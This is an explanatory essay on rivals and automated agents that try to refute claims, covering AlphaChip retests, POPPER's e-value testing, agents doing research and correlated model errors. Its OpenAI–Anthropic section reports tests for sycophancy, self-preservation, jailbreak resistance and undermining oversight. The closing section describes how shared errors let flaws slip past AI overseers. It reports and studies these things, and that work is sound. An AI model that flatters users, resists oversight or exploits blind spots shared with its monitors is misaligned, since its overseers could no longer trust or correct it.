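The updated test makes it much harder for Google to blame the setup. A defender could still object that it used 256 collecting processes instead of 512, but Google's own earlier work suggests that adding more mainly saves time. AlphaChip is also unpredictable. On one machine, with the same design and random seed, one run learned successfully and another did not. The group repeated failed runs, but a proponent could still argue that another attempt might have succeeded.

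The evidence on public designs favors the critics, but it does not settle the original claim, which was about Google's own chips. Goldie and colleagues describe a blind comparison on 20 blocks in which AlphaChip beat one commercial program 13 to 4, with 3 ties, and another 15 to 1, with 4 ties. They say the software licenses forbid publishing such comparisons, and the blocks themselves are secret. They also report that Google has used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of chips. This is good evidence that Google's engineers found the layouts useful, but not that properly tuned annealing would have done worse.

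### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly released models and published their findings on the same day. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI (2025) published a companion report.

Each company tested its rival's models using tests it already used internally. Anthropic examined whether OpenAI's models flattered users, reported wrongdoing, tried to preserve themselves or helped people do harm, and whether they were able to undermine safety tests and human oversight. According to *Technology Magazine*'s *What Can We Learn from OpenAI & Anthropic's AI Safety Test?*, the exercise also covered made-up answers, deception, resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's rules)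 and whether models follow the right instructions when instructions conflict. The models tested were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Both companies relaxed some of the safeguards around their models. This let the testers see what a model would do without a filter to stop it, but the results don't show how often an ordinary user would get a harmful answer. If a model did badly, its developer could reasonably say that the filter would have caught the problem, and the rival would have to test the full product to check.

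VentureBeat's *OpenAI–Anthropic cross-tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* reports that both companies found reasoning models from either lab resistant to jailbreaks, while general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were easier to misuse. This finding is more believable than one favoring each company's own products, because Anthropic had no commercial reason to praise o3 and OpenAI had none to criticize GPT-4.1.

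The reciprocal arrangement, however, gave each company a reason to be polite, because each knew that the other was about to publish a report on its models. This worry would be smaller if an outsider could repeat the tests and see what the companies had chosen not to emphasize.

By the time Anthropic published its report, OpenAI had launched GPT-5, which it said was substantially better on problems such as flattery and made-up answers. Anthropic had tested the older models, so its results could neither confirm nor refute that claim. A competitor testing public models also learns nothing about unreleased ones, and little about how the developer trained its models.

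The exercise was more like an inspection than a test of a disputed claim. It could reveal faults the developer had missed, but neither company had taken a position on the results, so neither had much to concede.

### AI agents and unpublished research

Forecasts like *AI 2027* depend on AI agents soon doing AI research themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that most of the evidence for this comes from tasks with a fixed score to improve. Much research consists of deciding what to try and noticing when it isn't working.

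Kirgis and colleagues ran what they call a shadow evaluation. They took the main questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public, so agents couldn't look up the answers. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

One question was how the personas of language models are structured and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a type of model for tables was built for. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Each had six days, $3,000 of model use, GPU time for experiments and web access.

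The reviewers gave the personas paper 2 out of 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments without help, but they showed poor judgment. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after 5. The other tried a few detectors, failed, and wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a "huge leap" and compared it to proof by example.

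The agents could send drafts to an AI reviewer built into the setup, but it accepted none in fifteen rounds of revision. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. Both finished with more than half their model budget unspent.

### How fair was the grading?

The reviewers were coauthors of the study, knew that an AI had written the papers, and had spent months on their own answers to the same questions. A critic would notice that two members of the core team, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, and that a third, Stephan Rabanser, is an author of one of the original papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace.

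The reviewers were never given a human-written paper on either question with its authorship hidden, so the chance that they would fail a good enough paper is unknown. That chance may not be small. Kirgis and colleagues cite experiments at NeurIPS in which a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If a good enough paper has a 50% chance of passing any one committee, two such papers would both fail a quarter of the time.

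Scores of 1 and 2 are well below the borderline, though, and some of the evidence doesn't depend on the reviewers' opinions. Both papers ran onto a tenth page when the limit was nine, which would have disqualified them before review. The personas paper had no figures in its main text, while the original had 15.

The harness, the software that runs the agents, is a more serious worry. A bug forced it to restart 14 times in one project and 5 in the other, and the agent lost part of its memory each time. Kirgis and colleagues therefore repeated the table-data project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's own harness. The new agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made many of the same mistakes, although it found a real dataset of the right kind, while the earlier agent had relied mostly on artificial ones.

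This makes the bug an unlikely explanation, but the study covers only two questions. It also leaves out Anthropic's strongest model, Claude Fable 5. Kirgis and colleagues say that the company deliberately limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research, so outsiders couldn't test whether it would do better. They plan further tests with newer models, including Opus 5.

The result counts against the claim that mid-2026 agents can do open-ended research alone. It is much weaker evidence about whether they speed up research that people direct. For example, OpenAI claims that GPT-5.6 Sol saved its researchers several weeks by helping to train a smaller model, which could be true even if Sol can't write a good conference paper.

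Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues also asked twelve of their collaborators for predictions. The median forecast gave the agents a 30% chance of a weak acceptance or better. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering wrongly expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix. The study plainly reports both this mistake and the agents' failures.

### What a rival needs to refute a claim

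| Retest | What the testers could examine | Cost | What the claimant conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Lab | X-ray data for the claimed products | Experts' time, with no new synthesis | Novelty to science, and four of 40 successes |
| AlphaChip | Code with hidden parts, one Google design and, from 2024, a pre-trained model | Roughly $19,000 of cloud computing for one run on each of nine cases, plus years of work | Nothing important in Goldie and colleagues' reply |
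| OpenAI and Anthropic | Public models with some safeguards off | Staff time, using tests they already had | No agreed claim to concede |
| AI agents | Full records of the runs, but not Anthropic's strongest model | Up to $3,000 of model use per run, plus GPU time and expert review | No single claimant had agreed to the test |

The AlphaChip cost figure is the hourly cloud price that Cheng and colleagues report, multiplied by their running times. It excludes failed runs and Google's spending on pre-training.

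The clearest concession came in the case where the critics had the data behind the claim. Four cases can't show that access caused it, and an academic team may find it easier to back down than a company that uses its method in commercial products. But access does affect how much confidence a claim deserves after surviving criticism. Suppose that half of all such claims are true, that rivals expose 80% of the false ones with full data but only 5% without it, and that nobody ever refutes a true one. An unrefuted claim is then 83% likely to be true if rivals have the data and 51% likely if they don't. So when a company keeps its data secret, the lack of a refutation should hardly raise anyone's confidence in its claim.

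Open data also limits how much a rival's bias can distort a retest. Kahng co-wrote RePlAce, one of the older programs that Google claimed to have beaten, so he had a reason to want AlphaChip to fail. But his group published its code and test designs, and other researchers, including one of the journal's reviewers, independently reproduced its annealing results. The A-Lab's critics were experimental chemists judging a machine that did part of their job, and the A-Lab team could answer them by re-examining the same X-ray patterns. Readers can check less of the agent study, because Kirgis and colleagues released their records only for the personas project. They withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the other project, which received the lower grade, because the original paper was not yet public.

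Publishing the data doesn't remove every advantage a rival has. Kahng's group improved its annealing program between its two tests, cutting the program's proxy cost by up to 26%, but ran AlphaChip mostly on Google's default settings. People tend to work harder on the method they expect to win. The extra work probably didn't decide the outcome here, because the group's older annealing program had already beaten pre-trained AlphaChip on proxy cost in two of the three 45-nanometer cases.

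Google could remove the remaining doubt by tuning AlphaChip and running it on the public designs itself. Patrick Madden, another critic, told *Communications of the ACM* that if the method works, Google could run the benchmarks and astonish everyone. The computing would cost little by Google's standards, and Kahng's group has published the designs, the scripts and the scores to beat.

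## Automated agents that design falsification tests

Outsiders needed years to retest Google's chip-design program. Nobody can spend that long on every hypothesis a language model writes, so researchers have started to automate the testing too. Huang and colleagues' POPPER system uses agents, which are language models that carry out a series of steps, such as writing and running code, without a person directing each one. The agents design tests of a claim and run them on existing data, and POPPER combines the results.

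### From a claim to a p-value

To test a claim such as "ZAP70 regulates the production of IL-2", POPPER starts with the null hypothesis that ZAP70 does not regulate it and looks for evidence against that hypothesis.

A design agent proposes a test. It can see how each database table is laid out but not the data inside, so it can't pick whichever comparison comes out best. It also receives a list of earlier tests and their results so that it can try something new. Before submitting a proposal, the agent has to criticize it, checking above all whether the test could succeed even if the claim were false.

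A relevance checker, which is another call to a language model, then scores the proposal from 0.1 to 1. In the runs that Huang and colleagues print in full, proposals scoring 0.8 went ahead and those scoring 0.6 did not.

POPPER's execution agent writes Python code for the approved test, runs it, fixes any errors and returns a p-value, the chance of getting a result at least as extreme if the test's null hypothesis is true. For claims about genes, the agent uses 22 tables containing about 85 million rows of data on topics such as gene activity, protein interactions and inherited variants. POPPER runs up to five tests on each of these claims.

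### How the evidence adds up

POPPER can't simply stop at the first small p-value. Someone who runs five independent tests of a false claim, and accepts any p-value below 0.1, will accept the claim 41% of the time. So POPPER turns each p-value into an e-value, a measure of evidence against the null hypothesis that cannot be negative and averages at most 1 when the null hypothesis is true. The formula is

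e = κp^(κ−1)

where κ is a number between 0 and 1 that Huang and colleagues choose in advance. With κ = 0.5, this is 0.5 divided by the square root of p. A p-value of 0.01 gives 5, a p-value of 0.25 gives 1, and a p-value of 1 gives 0.5. If the null hypothesis is true, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of the formula over that range is exactly 1.

POPPER multiplies the e-values from successive tests:

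E = e₁ × e₂ × … × eₙ

It validates the claim as soon as E reaches 1/α, where α is the highest false-pass rate the user will accept. For α = 0.1, the threshold is 10.

In her slides on *POPPER*, Jin (2025) notes that an e-value can be read as wealth. Suppose a gambler starts with $1 and bets against the null hypothesis, staking all the money on each new test. If the null hypothesis is true, the bets are fair at best, so the gambler has $1 or less on average. The chance of ever reaching $10 is therefore at most one in ten, since a higher chance would push the average above $1. This limit holds even if the gambler checks the winnings after every bet before deciding whether to continue.

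That freedom requires stronger evidence. A single test would need a p-value of 0.0025 or lower to validate a claim, and five tests with p-values of 0.1 would just miss, because the product of their e-values would be 9.9 and the threshold is 10.

### The ZAP70 claim in four rounds

The table below shows POPPER's tests of the ZAP70 claim. The factors are e-values with κ = 0.5.

| Round | Question | p-value | Factor | Product so far |
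|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does the ZAP70 protein bind to proteins in the IL-2 pathway? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | Does ZAP70's activity correlate with that of IL-2 pathway genes across tissues? | 0.0088 | 5.33 | 2.67 |
| 3 | Do variants that change ZAP70's activity also go with changes in the IL-2 pathway? | No result | 0.5 (inferred) | 1.33 |
| 4 | Do people with rare variants of the ZAP70 protein differ in immune traits related to IL-2? | 0.00047 | 23.1 | 30.8 |

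The e-values from the three tests that returned a p-value multiply to about 61.5, but Huang and colleagues report 30.78. POPPER probably counted the third round, which has no result, as a p-value of 1, which would halve the product. It did this in a run on another gene, LCP2, whose log they print. They don't print the log for ZAP70, but half of 61.5 is close to the figure they report.

In describing the method, Huang and colleagues instead write that POPPER records a failed experiment and moves on. Counting a failure as a factor of 0.5 is safer because it can only lower the product of the e-values. In a footnote to the published version, they warn that ignoring failures can make the e-value invalid if failure is related to the result the test would have given. For example, if the code crashed mostly when the evidence was weak, the completed tests would look too favorable.

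Both 61.5 and 30.78 exceed 10, so POPPER would have validated the claim either way. But it needed the correlation test in round 2, which many false claims would pass, as the first section argued. The results of the other three rounds multiply to only 5.8. In a run on a similar gene, GRAP2, using OpenAI's o1 model, the relevance checker gave almost the same test a score of 0.6 and rejected it on the grounds that a correlation across tissues is only indirect evidence of regulation. Whether ZAP70 passed after four rounds therefore depended on the checker accepting a test that it rejected in nearly the same form for GRAP2.

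### Assumptions behind the guarantee

A theorem guarantees that at most 10% of false claims will pass, but only if three assumptions hold. POPPER's own rules can ensure one of them, that the decision to stop depends only on the evidence so far. POPPER stops when the product reaches the threshold or when it runs out of tests.

Another assumption, called implication, is that if the claim is false, the null hypothesis of every test is true, so any apparent effect is due to chance. The design agent's self-criticism and the relevance checker are meant to enforce this, but they do so inconsistently. In the LCP2 run, the product had fallen to 0.4 after three rounds. The agent then tested whether LCP2 is more active in blood, spleen and a line of lymphocytes than in other tissues. It is (p = 0.00008), and the product rose to 22.7. The agent considered the same test for RAB39A but rejected it because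 a gene can be active in immune tissue for other reasons, an objection that applies equally to LCP2.

The checker also reviews only the proposal, not the code. For RAB39A, it approved a sensible test of whether variants near the gene affect immune traits related to IL-2. The execution agent then tested something else, and the false claim passed with a product of about a million. A large product therefore doesn't show that the tests were relevant.

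The remaining assumption is that each e-value is still fair given everything the agents knew beforehand. According to Jin, this means that the agents must not reuse data, must choose a dataset without looking at its contents, and must carry out the analysis properly. The GRAP2 run breaks the rule on reuse. All four of its tests used the same table of gene activity, and three of them examined the same correlation between GRAP2 and IL-2. Their p-values were 0.031, 0.18, 0.028 and 0.056, which give e-values of 2.8, 1.2, 3.0 and 2.1 and a product of 20.9. POPPER validated the claim, although no single test had an e-value above 3.

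Reusing data can also raise the false-pass rate. Suppose an agent tests a false claim and gets a p-value just under 0.1. It then runs the same test four more times under different names, which brings the product of the e-values above 10. If the first p-value is higher, the agent moves to a new table and runs one test there four times. This agent would pass 16% of false claims. POPPER's design agent is supposed to avoid redundant tests, but it sees the earlier p-values and so can tell which tables gave low ones.

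A similar problem arises when a language model was trained on text about a dataset, because it may be able to predict which tests will succeed without using the table. Huang and colleagues recommend using datasets that are less likely to appear in the training data. That is difficult in biology, where the largest datasets are public and well known.

The benchmark counts the claims about GRAP2 and LCP2 as correct, so POPPER gave the right verdict on both, but on doubtful evidence. Readers can tell that the evidence is doubtful only because Huang and colleagues printed the logs. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% had released code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run. A summary is a poor substitute for such records. The LCP2 summary reports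 a strong correlation with IL-2 and significant interactions with the proteins that regulate IL-2, but the agent never ran the correlation, because it wrongly believed the genes were missing from the table, and it found no such interactions.

### How often POPPER is right

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on three sets of claims. Two sets are about genes and the immune signals IL-2 and interferon-gamma, and their correct answers come from experiments in which biologists turned genes up or down in human T cells. The third, DiscoveryBench, contains claims from published research in six fields, including one that people used more swords and hatchets, and fewer daggers, from 1700 BCE onwards. Most of the tests used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5.

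| Claims | False claims passed | True claims passed | False claims passed without the checker | True claims passed without the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IL-2 | 8.2% | 58% | 34% | 90% |
| Interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 59% | 30% | 72% |
| DiscoveryBench | 10.3% | 64% | 13% | 61% |

The false-pass rates are close to the promised 10%. The relevance checker is clearly important for the gene claims. Without it, POPPER passed about four times as many false claims about IL-2. It also passed many more true ones, but a pass was weaker evidence that a claim was true. If an IL-2 claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true, a pass raises that to 0.88 with the checker but only 0.73 without it.

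Fisher's method, a standard way of combining p-values, did worse. It passed 17% to 31% of false claims, partly because it assumes independent tests and does not account for stopping early. POPPER's results also depended on the model. With Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, it passed 78% of the false claims about IL-2. With o1, it passed only 3% of them, but it also passed only 34% of the true ones. All of these models are old, and newer ones might make fewer reasoning and coding mistakes.

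### What the shuffled data leave out

The false-pass rates have a serious problem. Huang and colleagues created claims that were certain to be false by shuffling columns in the tables, which breaks any link between a gene and the rest of the data. But shuffling also removes the misleading links that make real false claims look true, such as those between IL-2 and the other genes that T cells use, so POPPER will correctly find nothing in a shuffled table.

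The 8.2% figure therefore shows that POPPER rarely accepts a hypothesis because of chance patterns, but it does not measure how often POPPER would accept a gene that is only correlated with IL-2, which is the mistake a biologist would worry about most. Shuffling also hides the effect of training data, because having memorized the real table does not help with a shuffled one.

A better check would use false claims with realistic misleading evidence. One way to do this is to simulate the data. *DrugTargetWorld* (2026) tests agents on simulated medical databases in which the researchers know which molecules cause heart disease and which are only associated with it. Across 540 trials of nine agents, Claude Opus 5 scored highest, with 40 out of 100, followed by GPT-5.6 Sol with 35. The score combines several skills, including finding the right molecule and spotting biases, so it can't be converted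 into a false-pass rate. But the low scores suggest that separating causes from associations remains difficult for models much stronger than those in POPPER.

### POPPER and the human experts

The comparison with nine human experts has the same limitation, because the experts worked on the same benchmark. According to Jin's slides, POPPER and the experts each accepted six of nine true claims. POPPER's false-pass rate was 11.1% and the experts' was 22.2%, a difference between one false claim and two.

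POPPER wrote 3.6 times as much code as the experts and ran 2.5 times as many statistical tests. The experts could use only the tables supplied and could not look up the gene in question. Two of the nine experts described themselves as beginners at analyzing genetic data, and six had never done a laboratory experiment. The study therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that POPPER analyzes these tables about as well as a trained analyst and much faster. It does not compare POPPER with a biologist who is free to design an experiment.

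### Why POPPER fails

Huang and colleagues also collected 128 runs in which POPPER reached the wrong verdict and had o1 sort them by cause. They checked 30 of o1's labels by hand and agreed with 93% of them.

| Cause | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| The agent misread a p-value or ignored its context | 35.9% |
| The agent did not find an effective test | 28.1% |
| The test could succeed even if the claim was false | 17.2% |
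| The code did not carry out the test correctly | 8.6% |
| The agent did not find the relevant data | 7.0% |

Only one run involved made-up data or results, and there was no sign of an agent manipulating an analysis to get a low p-value. Most failures came from misjudging what a number meant. The e-value formula cannot correct such errors because it uses whatever p-value it is given.

This list probably understates the problem of irrelevant tests, because it covers only wrong verdicts and so leaves out the runs on GRAP2 and LCP2, which count as successes. In a separate check of 90 proposed tests, three of the researchers rated 77% strongly relevant, while the relevance checker gave that rating to about 85%.

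### Five hundred genes

Suppose a drug company used POPPER to screen 500 genes, of which 50 really regulate IL-2. At the measured rates, 29 of the 50 would pass, along with 37 of the other 450. Fewer than half of the genes that passed would be real, even though the rate at which false claims passed was within POPPER's stated limit. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this danger, noting that if every claim tested is false, every claim that passes is a mistake.

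They suggest controlling the proportion of false claims among those that pass, with a method that ranks claims by e-value. To keep the expected proportion below 10%, the company would accept the top k genes only if each had a product of at least 500/(0.1 × k), which is 500 for ten genes. ZAP70, with a product of 30.78, would pass only if at least 162 other genes did too. POPPER stops testing once the product reaches 10, so for a screen like this it would have to continue past that point, with more independent data than it used for GRAP2.

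### Why POPPER cannot refute a claim

Despite its name, POPPER tries to refute the claim's negation rather than the claim itself. When the product reaches 10, it rejects "ZAP70 does not regulate IL-2" and so validates the claim. If it runs out of tests first, it has failed to validate the claim but has not refuted it.

No result can count against ZAP70 in this system. The worst possible p-value, 1, halves the product, as does a test that never ran. Users may not realize this, because POPPER instructs the model that writes the final summary to conclude "False" whenever the tests fail to reject the null hypothesis. At the rates measured for IL-2, a claim with even prior odds would still be true 31% of the time when POPPER called it false. The skeptic's harsh test in the second section had the same weakness.

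A careful skeptic would want a system that can find evidence against a claim as well as for it. An agent could do this by making the claim the null hypothesis, but the claim would first have to predict something definite. For example, "ZAP70 regulates IL-2" is compatible with almost any change in IL-2. The proponent might agree that the claim means that removing ZAP70 from T cells will reduce their IL-2 by at least 50%, while the skeptic expects a fall of no more than 10%.

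The agent would then keep two running products, one against each prediction. The table shows what one experiment would contribute to each product if it measured the fall with a standard error of 10 percentage points.

| Measured fall in IL-2 | Evidence against "at most 10%" | Evidence against "at least 50%" | Verdict at a threshold of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.7 | 89 | Claim refuted |
| 30% | 3.3 | 3.3 | Undecided |
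| 60% | 934 | 0.5 | Claim validated |

If repeated experiments kept giving about 30%, both products would eventually pass 10. The agent could then report that both sides were wrong instead of naming a winner.

The implication assumption also changes. A refutation is valid only if a true claim would lead to the predicted fall. This depends on the auxiliary assumptions that the cells have lost ZAP70, that no other protein has taken over its job, and that the assay can detect a change. The agent would have to check these with controls before the main experiment.

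An agent restricted to existing tables could rarely do any of this. *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* (2026) argues that every claim produced with an agent's help should come with evidence that someone tried to refute it, and that agents should design experiments that can distinguish between explanations instead of only reanalyzing old data. It notes that nobody has yet used POPPER with physical experiments. Huang and colleagues say their framework allows them because it accepts any procedure that returns a valid p-value, but Jin calls laboratory data collection a "dream" in slides.

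### Agents that argue for rival theories

Evidence can also count in both directions when a claim is tested against a rival theory. In *Automated Adversarial Collaboration for Advancing Theory Building in the Cognitive Sciences*, Chandramouli, Kachergis and Jagadish (2026) have language models represent competing theories and propose experiments to decide between them. The models take the place of human opponents here, whereas in the dispute over minority faces, models helped human opponents draft a study.

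Each agent starts with a theory and at least one computer model of it, which another language-model program usually writes. The system finds where the models' predictions differ, and the agents use these differences to propose experiments that favor their own theory over its rivals. The system discards badly formed proposals and chooses the most informative of the rest. It records every theory's prediction before looking at the result, then updates its confidence in each theory. The agents interpret the result, criticize one another and may revise their models before the next cycle.

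The system chooses experiments by expected information gain, which is how much a result should reduce uncertainty about which theory is right, averaged over the possible results. With two theories, uncertainty ranges from zero bits for someone who is sure which is right to one bit for someone who gives them equal odds.

Suppose an experiment has two possible results, yes and no. One theory gives yes a probability of q₁ and the other gives it q₂. At equal priors,

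gain = H((q₁ + q₂)/2) − (H(q₁) + H(q₂))/2

where H(q) = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) is the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event with probability q. The formula takes the total uncertainty about the result and subtracts the part that would remain even if someone knew which theory was true.

If the theories predict 0.9 and 0.2, the gain is 0.993 − 0.595, or 0.40 bits. If they predict 0.6 and 0.5, it is 0.9928 − 0.9855, or 0.007 bits.

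| Predictions for "yes" | Belief in the first theory after "yes" | Belief in the first theory after "no" | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.2 | 82% | 11% | 0.40 bits |
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 55% | 44% | 0.007 bits |
| 0.9 and 0.2, but 40% of answers are random | 70% | 28% | 0.13 bits |

The first experiment is expected to give more than fifty times as much information as the second. Human opponents also look for informative experiments when they search for a situation in which they expect different results, but they have to estimate how informative each one is without calculating it. In the disagreement about an AI tutor, the company gave a 90% chance that homework marks would rise and the psychologist gave 80%, so the expected information from testing this is 0.014 bits.

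This calculation would also have been useful for ZAP70. A rival theory could be that ZAP70 and IL-2 rise and fall together only because T cells contain both. Suppose the correlation test has a 95% chance of succeeding if ZAP70 regulates IL-2 and a 90% chance if the rival is right, which gives an expected gain of 0.007 bits. If removing and restoring the ZAP70 gene has a 90% chance of succeeding under the first theory and a 5% chance under the rival, the expected gain is 0.62 bits. A system that chose tests by expected gain would not have run the correlation test.

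### Which theories survived the noise

Chandramouli and colleagues tried their system on three well-known theories of how people sort things into categories. According to the Generalized Context Model (GCM), people compare a new item with examples they remember. In RULEX, they learn a simple rule and memorize the exceptions. In SUSTAIN, they group similar items into clusters and start a new cluster when an item surprises them.

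The researchers tested the system on artificial answers, with no human participants. They generated the answers from one theory at a time and checked whether the system could identify that theory. To make this harder, they replaced up to 40% of the answers with random ones.

With no random answers, the system identified all three theories every time. It identified GCM at every noise level and reliably identified SUSTAIN at all but the highest. It could no longer identify RULEX once more than 10% of the answers were random, and a rival theory usually beat RULEX on data RULEX had produced.

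Noise should make every theory harder to identify, as the last row of the table above suggests, but it doesn't explain why RULEX did so much worse than the others. Chandramouli and colleagues suspect that the program writes better models of GCM and SUSTAIN than of RULEX. If so, RULEX lost because the program modeled it poorly. A human proponent would probably notice this and object that the model wasn't a fair version of the theory.

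The same bias makes the system's perfect record on GCM cases less impressive, because a system that always answered "GCM" would also get every one right. The noiseless results are better evidence that the method works, since the system could not have identified all three theories by favoring one.

The true theory was also always one of the three candidates, which scientists can't count on. If every candidate is wrong, the system will still find the experiment that best separates them and report which candidate did best. The Cogitate study of consciousness had a similar problem because it tested only two of more than 200 theories.

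Letting the agents revise their theories after each result has advantages, but they may use the revisions to explain away unwelcome results. Kahneman and Treisman could always do this within minutes, and a language model can presumably do it in seconds. But a revised theory has to predict the result of the next experiment before anyone sees the data, so a bad excuse may lead to a failed prediction. The protocol that Mellers and colleagues wrote for human opponents gives each side a second experiment for much the same reason. Chandramouli and colleagues plan to replace the artificial answers with a more realistic simulation of human behavior, and eventually with people.

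### Challenging drug targets

Xing notes in *TRIAGE* that more than 90% of drug candidates fail in clinical trials, often because the target, the molecule the drug acts on, turns out not to control the disease or to be unsafe to alter. TRIAGE is meant to discard such targets before anyone pays for a trial. One agent nominates targets and two others challenge them, one by searching for evidence and the other by simulating what would happen if a drug disturbed the target.

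Unlike POPPER, TRIAGE challenges the claim itself. Xing evaluates it using the outcomes of past trials, among other data, though the abstract gives no scores. Overall accuracy would be a poor measure, because a system that rejected every target would be right more than 90% of the time. A company would need to know how many successful drugs TRIAGE would have rejected.

Past trial results are also an imperfect test of whether a challenger is correct. A drug can fail because of its dose or side effects even when the target was right, so a challenger that correctly defended the target would be scored as wrong. The language model's training data may also include the trial results. Xing could avoid that problem by testing TRIAGE only on trials that reported their results after the training data ended.

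## Whether a second AI model is an independent opponent

A developer can make one language model oppose another by telling it to find fault. This gives the second model a different goal, but it may still overlook the same mistakes as the first. The chemists who examined the A-Lab's new materials wanted to find errors, and they also knew about disordered crystals that were missing from the A-Lab's databases. Without that knowledge, they might have searched the same databases and found nothing wrong.

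### Opposite goals and the same data

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Dionizije Fa and Marko Culjak (2026) gave two agents the same data and opposite goals. The data came from a 2017–2018 American health survey that measured vitamin D in people's blood and scored their symptoms of depression from 0 to 27. Fa and Culjak told one agent to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms, and the other to find no link. Both agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex and had to make choices an epidemiologist could defend, but they had some freedom over whom to include and what to adjust for.

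| Agent's goal | Change in depression score per 10 nmol/L more vitamin D | 95% confidence interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find fewer symptoms | −0.045 | −0.068 to −0.023 | 0.0006 |
| Find no link | +0.005 | −0.050 to +0.060 | 0.855 |

Each agent reported what it had been told to find, but their estimates conflict much less than their conclusions. The second agent's interval includes the first agent's estimate of −0.045, so its analysis did not rule out that effect but was too imprecise to detect it. An agent can easily find "no link" by running an imprecise analysis. Both analyses also indicate that any link is tiny. By the first agent's estimate, someone with 50 nmol/L more vitamin D would score about 0.2 points lower.

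The experiment also shows less about the agents' own ingenuity than it seems to, because GPT-5.2 had written instructions that fixed many of their choices. The first agent had to use the survey's statistical weights and adjust for a long list of factors, including income and smoking. The second had to ignore the weights and adjust for little more than age and sex. If either agent didn't get the result it was meant to get, it was to try one more defensible analysis.

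If the two agents kept arguing, the first could object that the second had ignored income, and the second could object that the first had adjusted for body weight, which depression may itself affect. Each objection would lead to another analysis that the other side could criticize. None of these analyses could show whether vitamin D protects against depression, because depressed people may go outdoors less and so get less sunlight, and the survey measured everyone only once. A trial that gave vitamin D to randomly chosen people could break the stalemate, because the two sides expect different results and neither already has the data.

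Reanalyzing old data largely settled the dispute over income and happiness, but that dispute was about a pattern in the data, not about what caused it.

Fa and Culjak propose that each claim come with the best attempt to refute it. Authors would also submit an analysis that anyone can run, and reviewers could use their own agents to try to break it. Scientists used to have a good excuse for skipping such checks because they took time, but an agent can now attack an analysis with as little effort as it takes to produce one.

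Publishing an attempted refutation alongside a claim seems a good habit, and it would have warned readers that the vitamin D result depends on the choice of analysis. But nobody can easily verify that the attempt was the best one, so an author could publish a weak attack that the claim survives. Fa and Culjak also suggest using the same agent as author and critic, which changes the agent's goal but not what it overlooks.

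### How much shared errors matter

Suppose each of two models misses a flaw with probability 0.2. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.04. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, and each model misses with probability p,

chance that both miss = p² + ρp(1 − p)

With a correlation of 0.6, the chance that both models miss a flaw is 0.04 + 0.6 × 0.16, or 0.136. Out of 1,000 flaws, 136 would get past both models, instead of the 40 expected if their misses were independent. The second model still finds 80% of all flaws, but only 32% of those the first model missed, which are the ones it was added to find.

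Several teams have measured how alike models' errors are, though not always in a form that fits this formula. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared hundreds of models on multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices among the wrong answers. On another, where most questions had more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. The 60% and 42% cover only the questions that both models got wrong and leave out how often that happened, so they are not correlations of 0.6 and 0.42. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

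Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would predict in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Among 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. Models acting as judges also gave higher marks to models like themselves. One large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a large Llama model's. But on multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen had scored 41% and the Llama 51%.

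The newest figures are for judges that choose the better of two responses. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91–93% of the time on one dataset, but that their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. Hossain and colleagues express this as an effective number of judges,

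effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

where n is the actual number. The three judges count as 1.4 independent ones, and a hundred like them would count as only 1.8. This number describes how much averaging the votes reduces random error, and it does not predict how often the majority will be right.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested how well models find flaws, a somewhat different task from choosing between two responses. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. In one round of reviews, a new session of the same model found 56 of the errors and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 found 64, with 35 found by both. Both missed 65, while independent reviewers with the same success rates would both have missed about 54. The correlation between the two reviewers' results was 0.31.

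The table applies these correlations to two models that each miss 20% of flaws.

| Pair of models | Correlation | Flaws that both miss, out of 1,000 | Share of the first model's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 40 | 80% |
| A leading commercial judge and a small open one | 0.07 | 51 | 74% |
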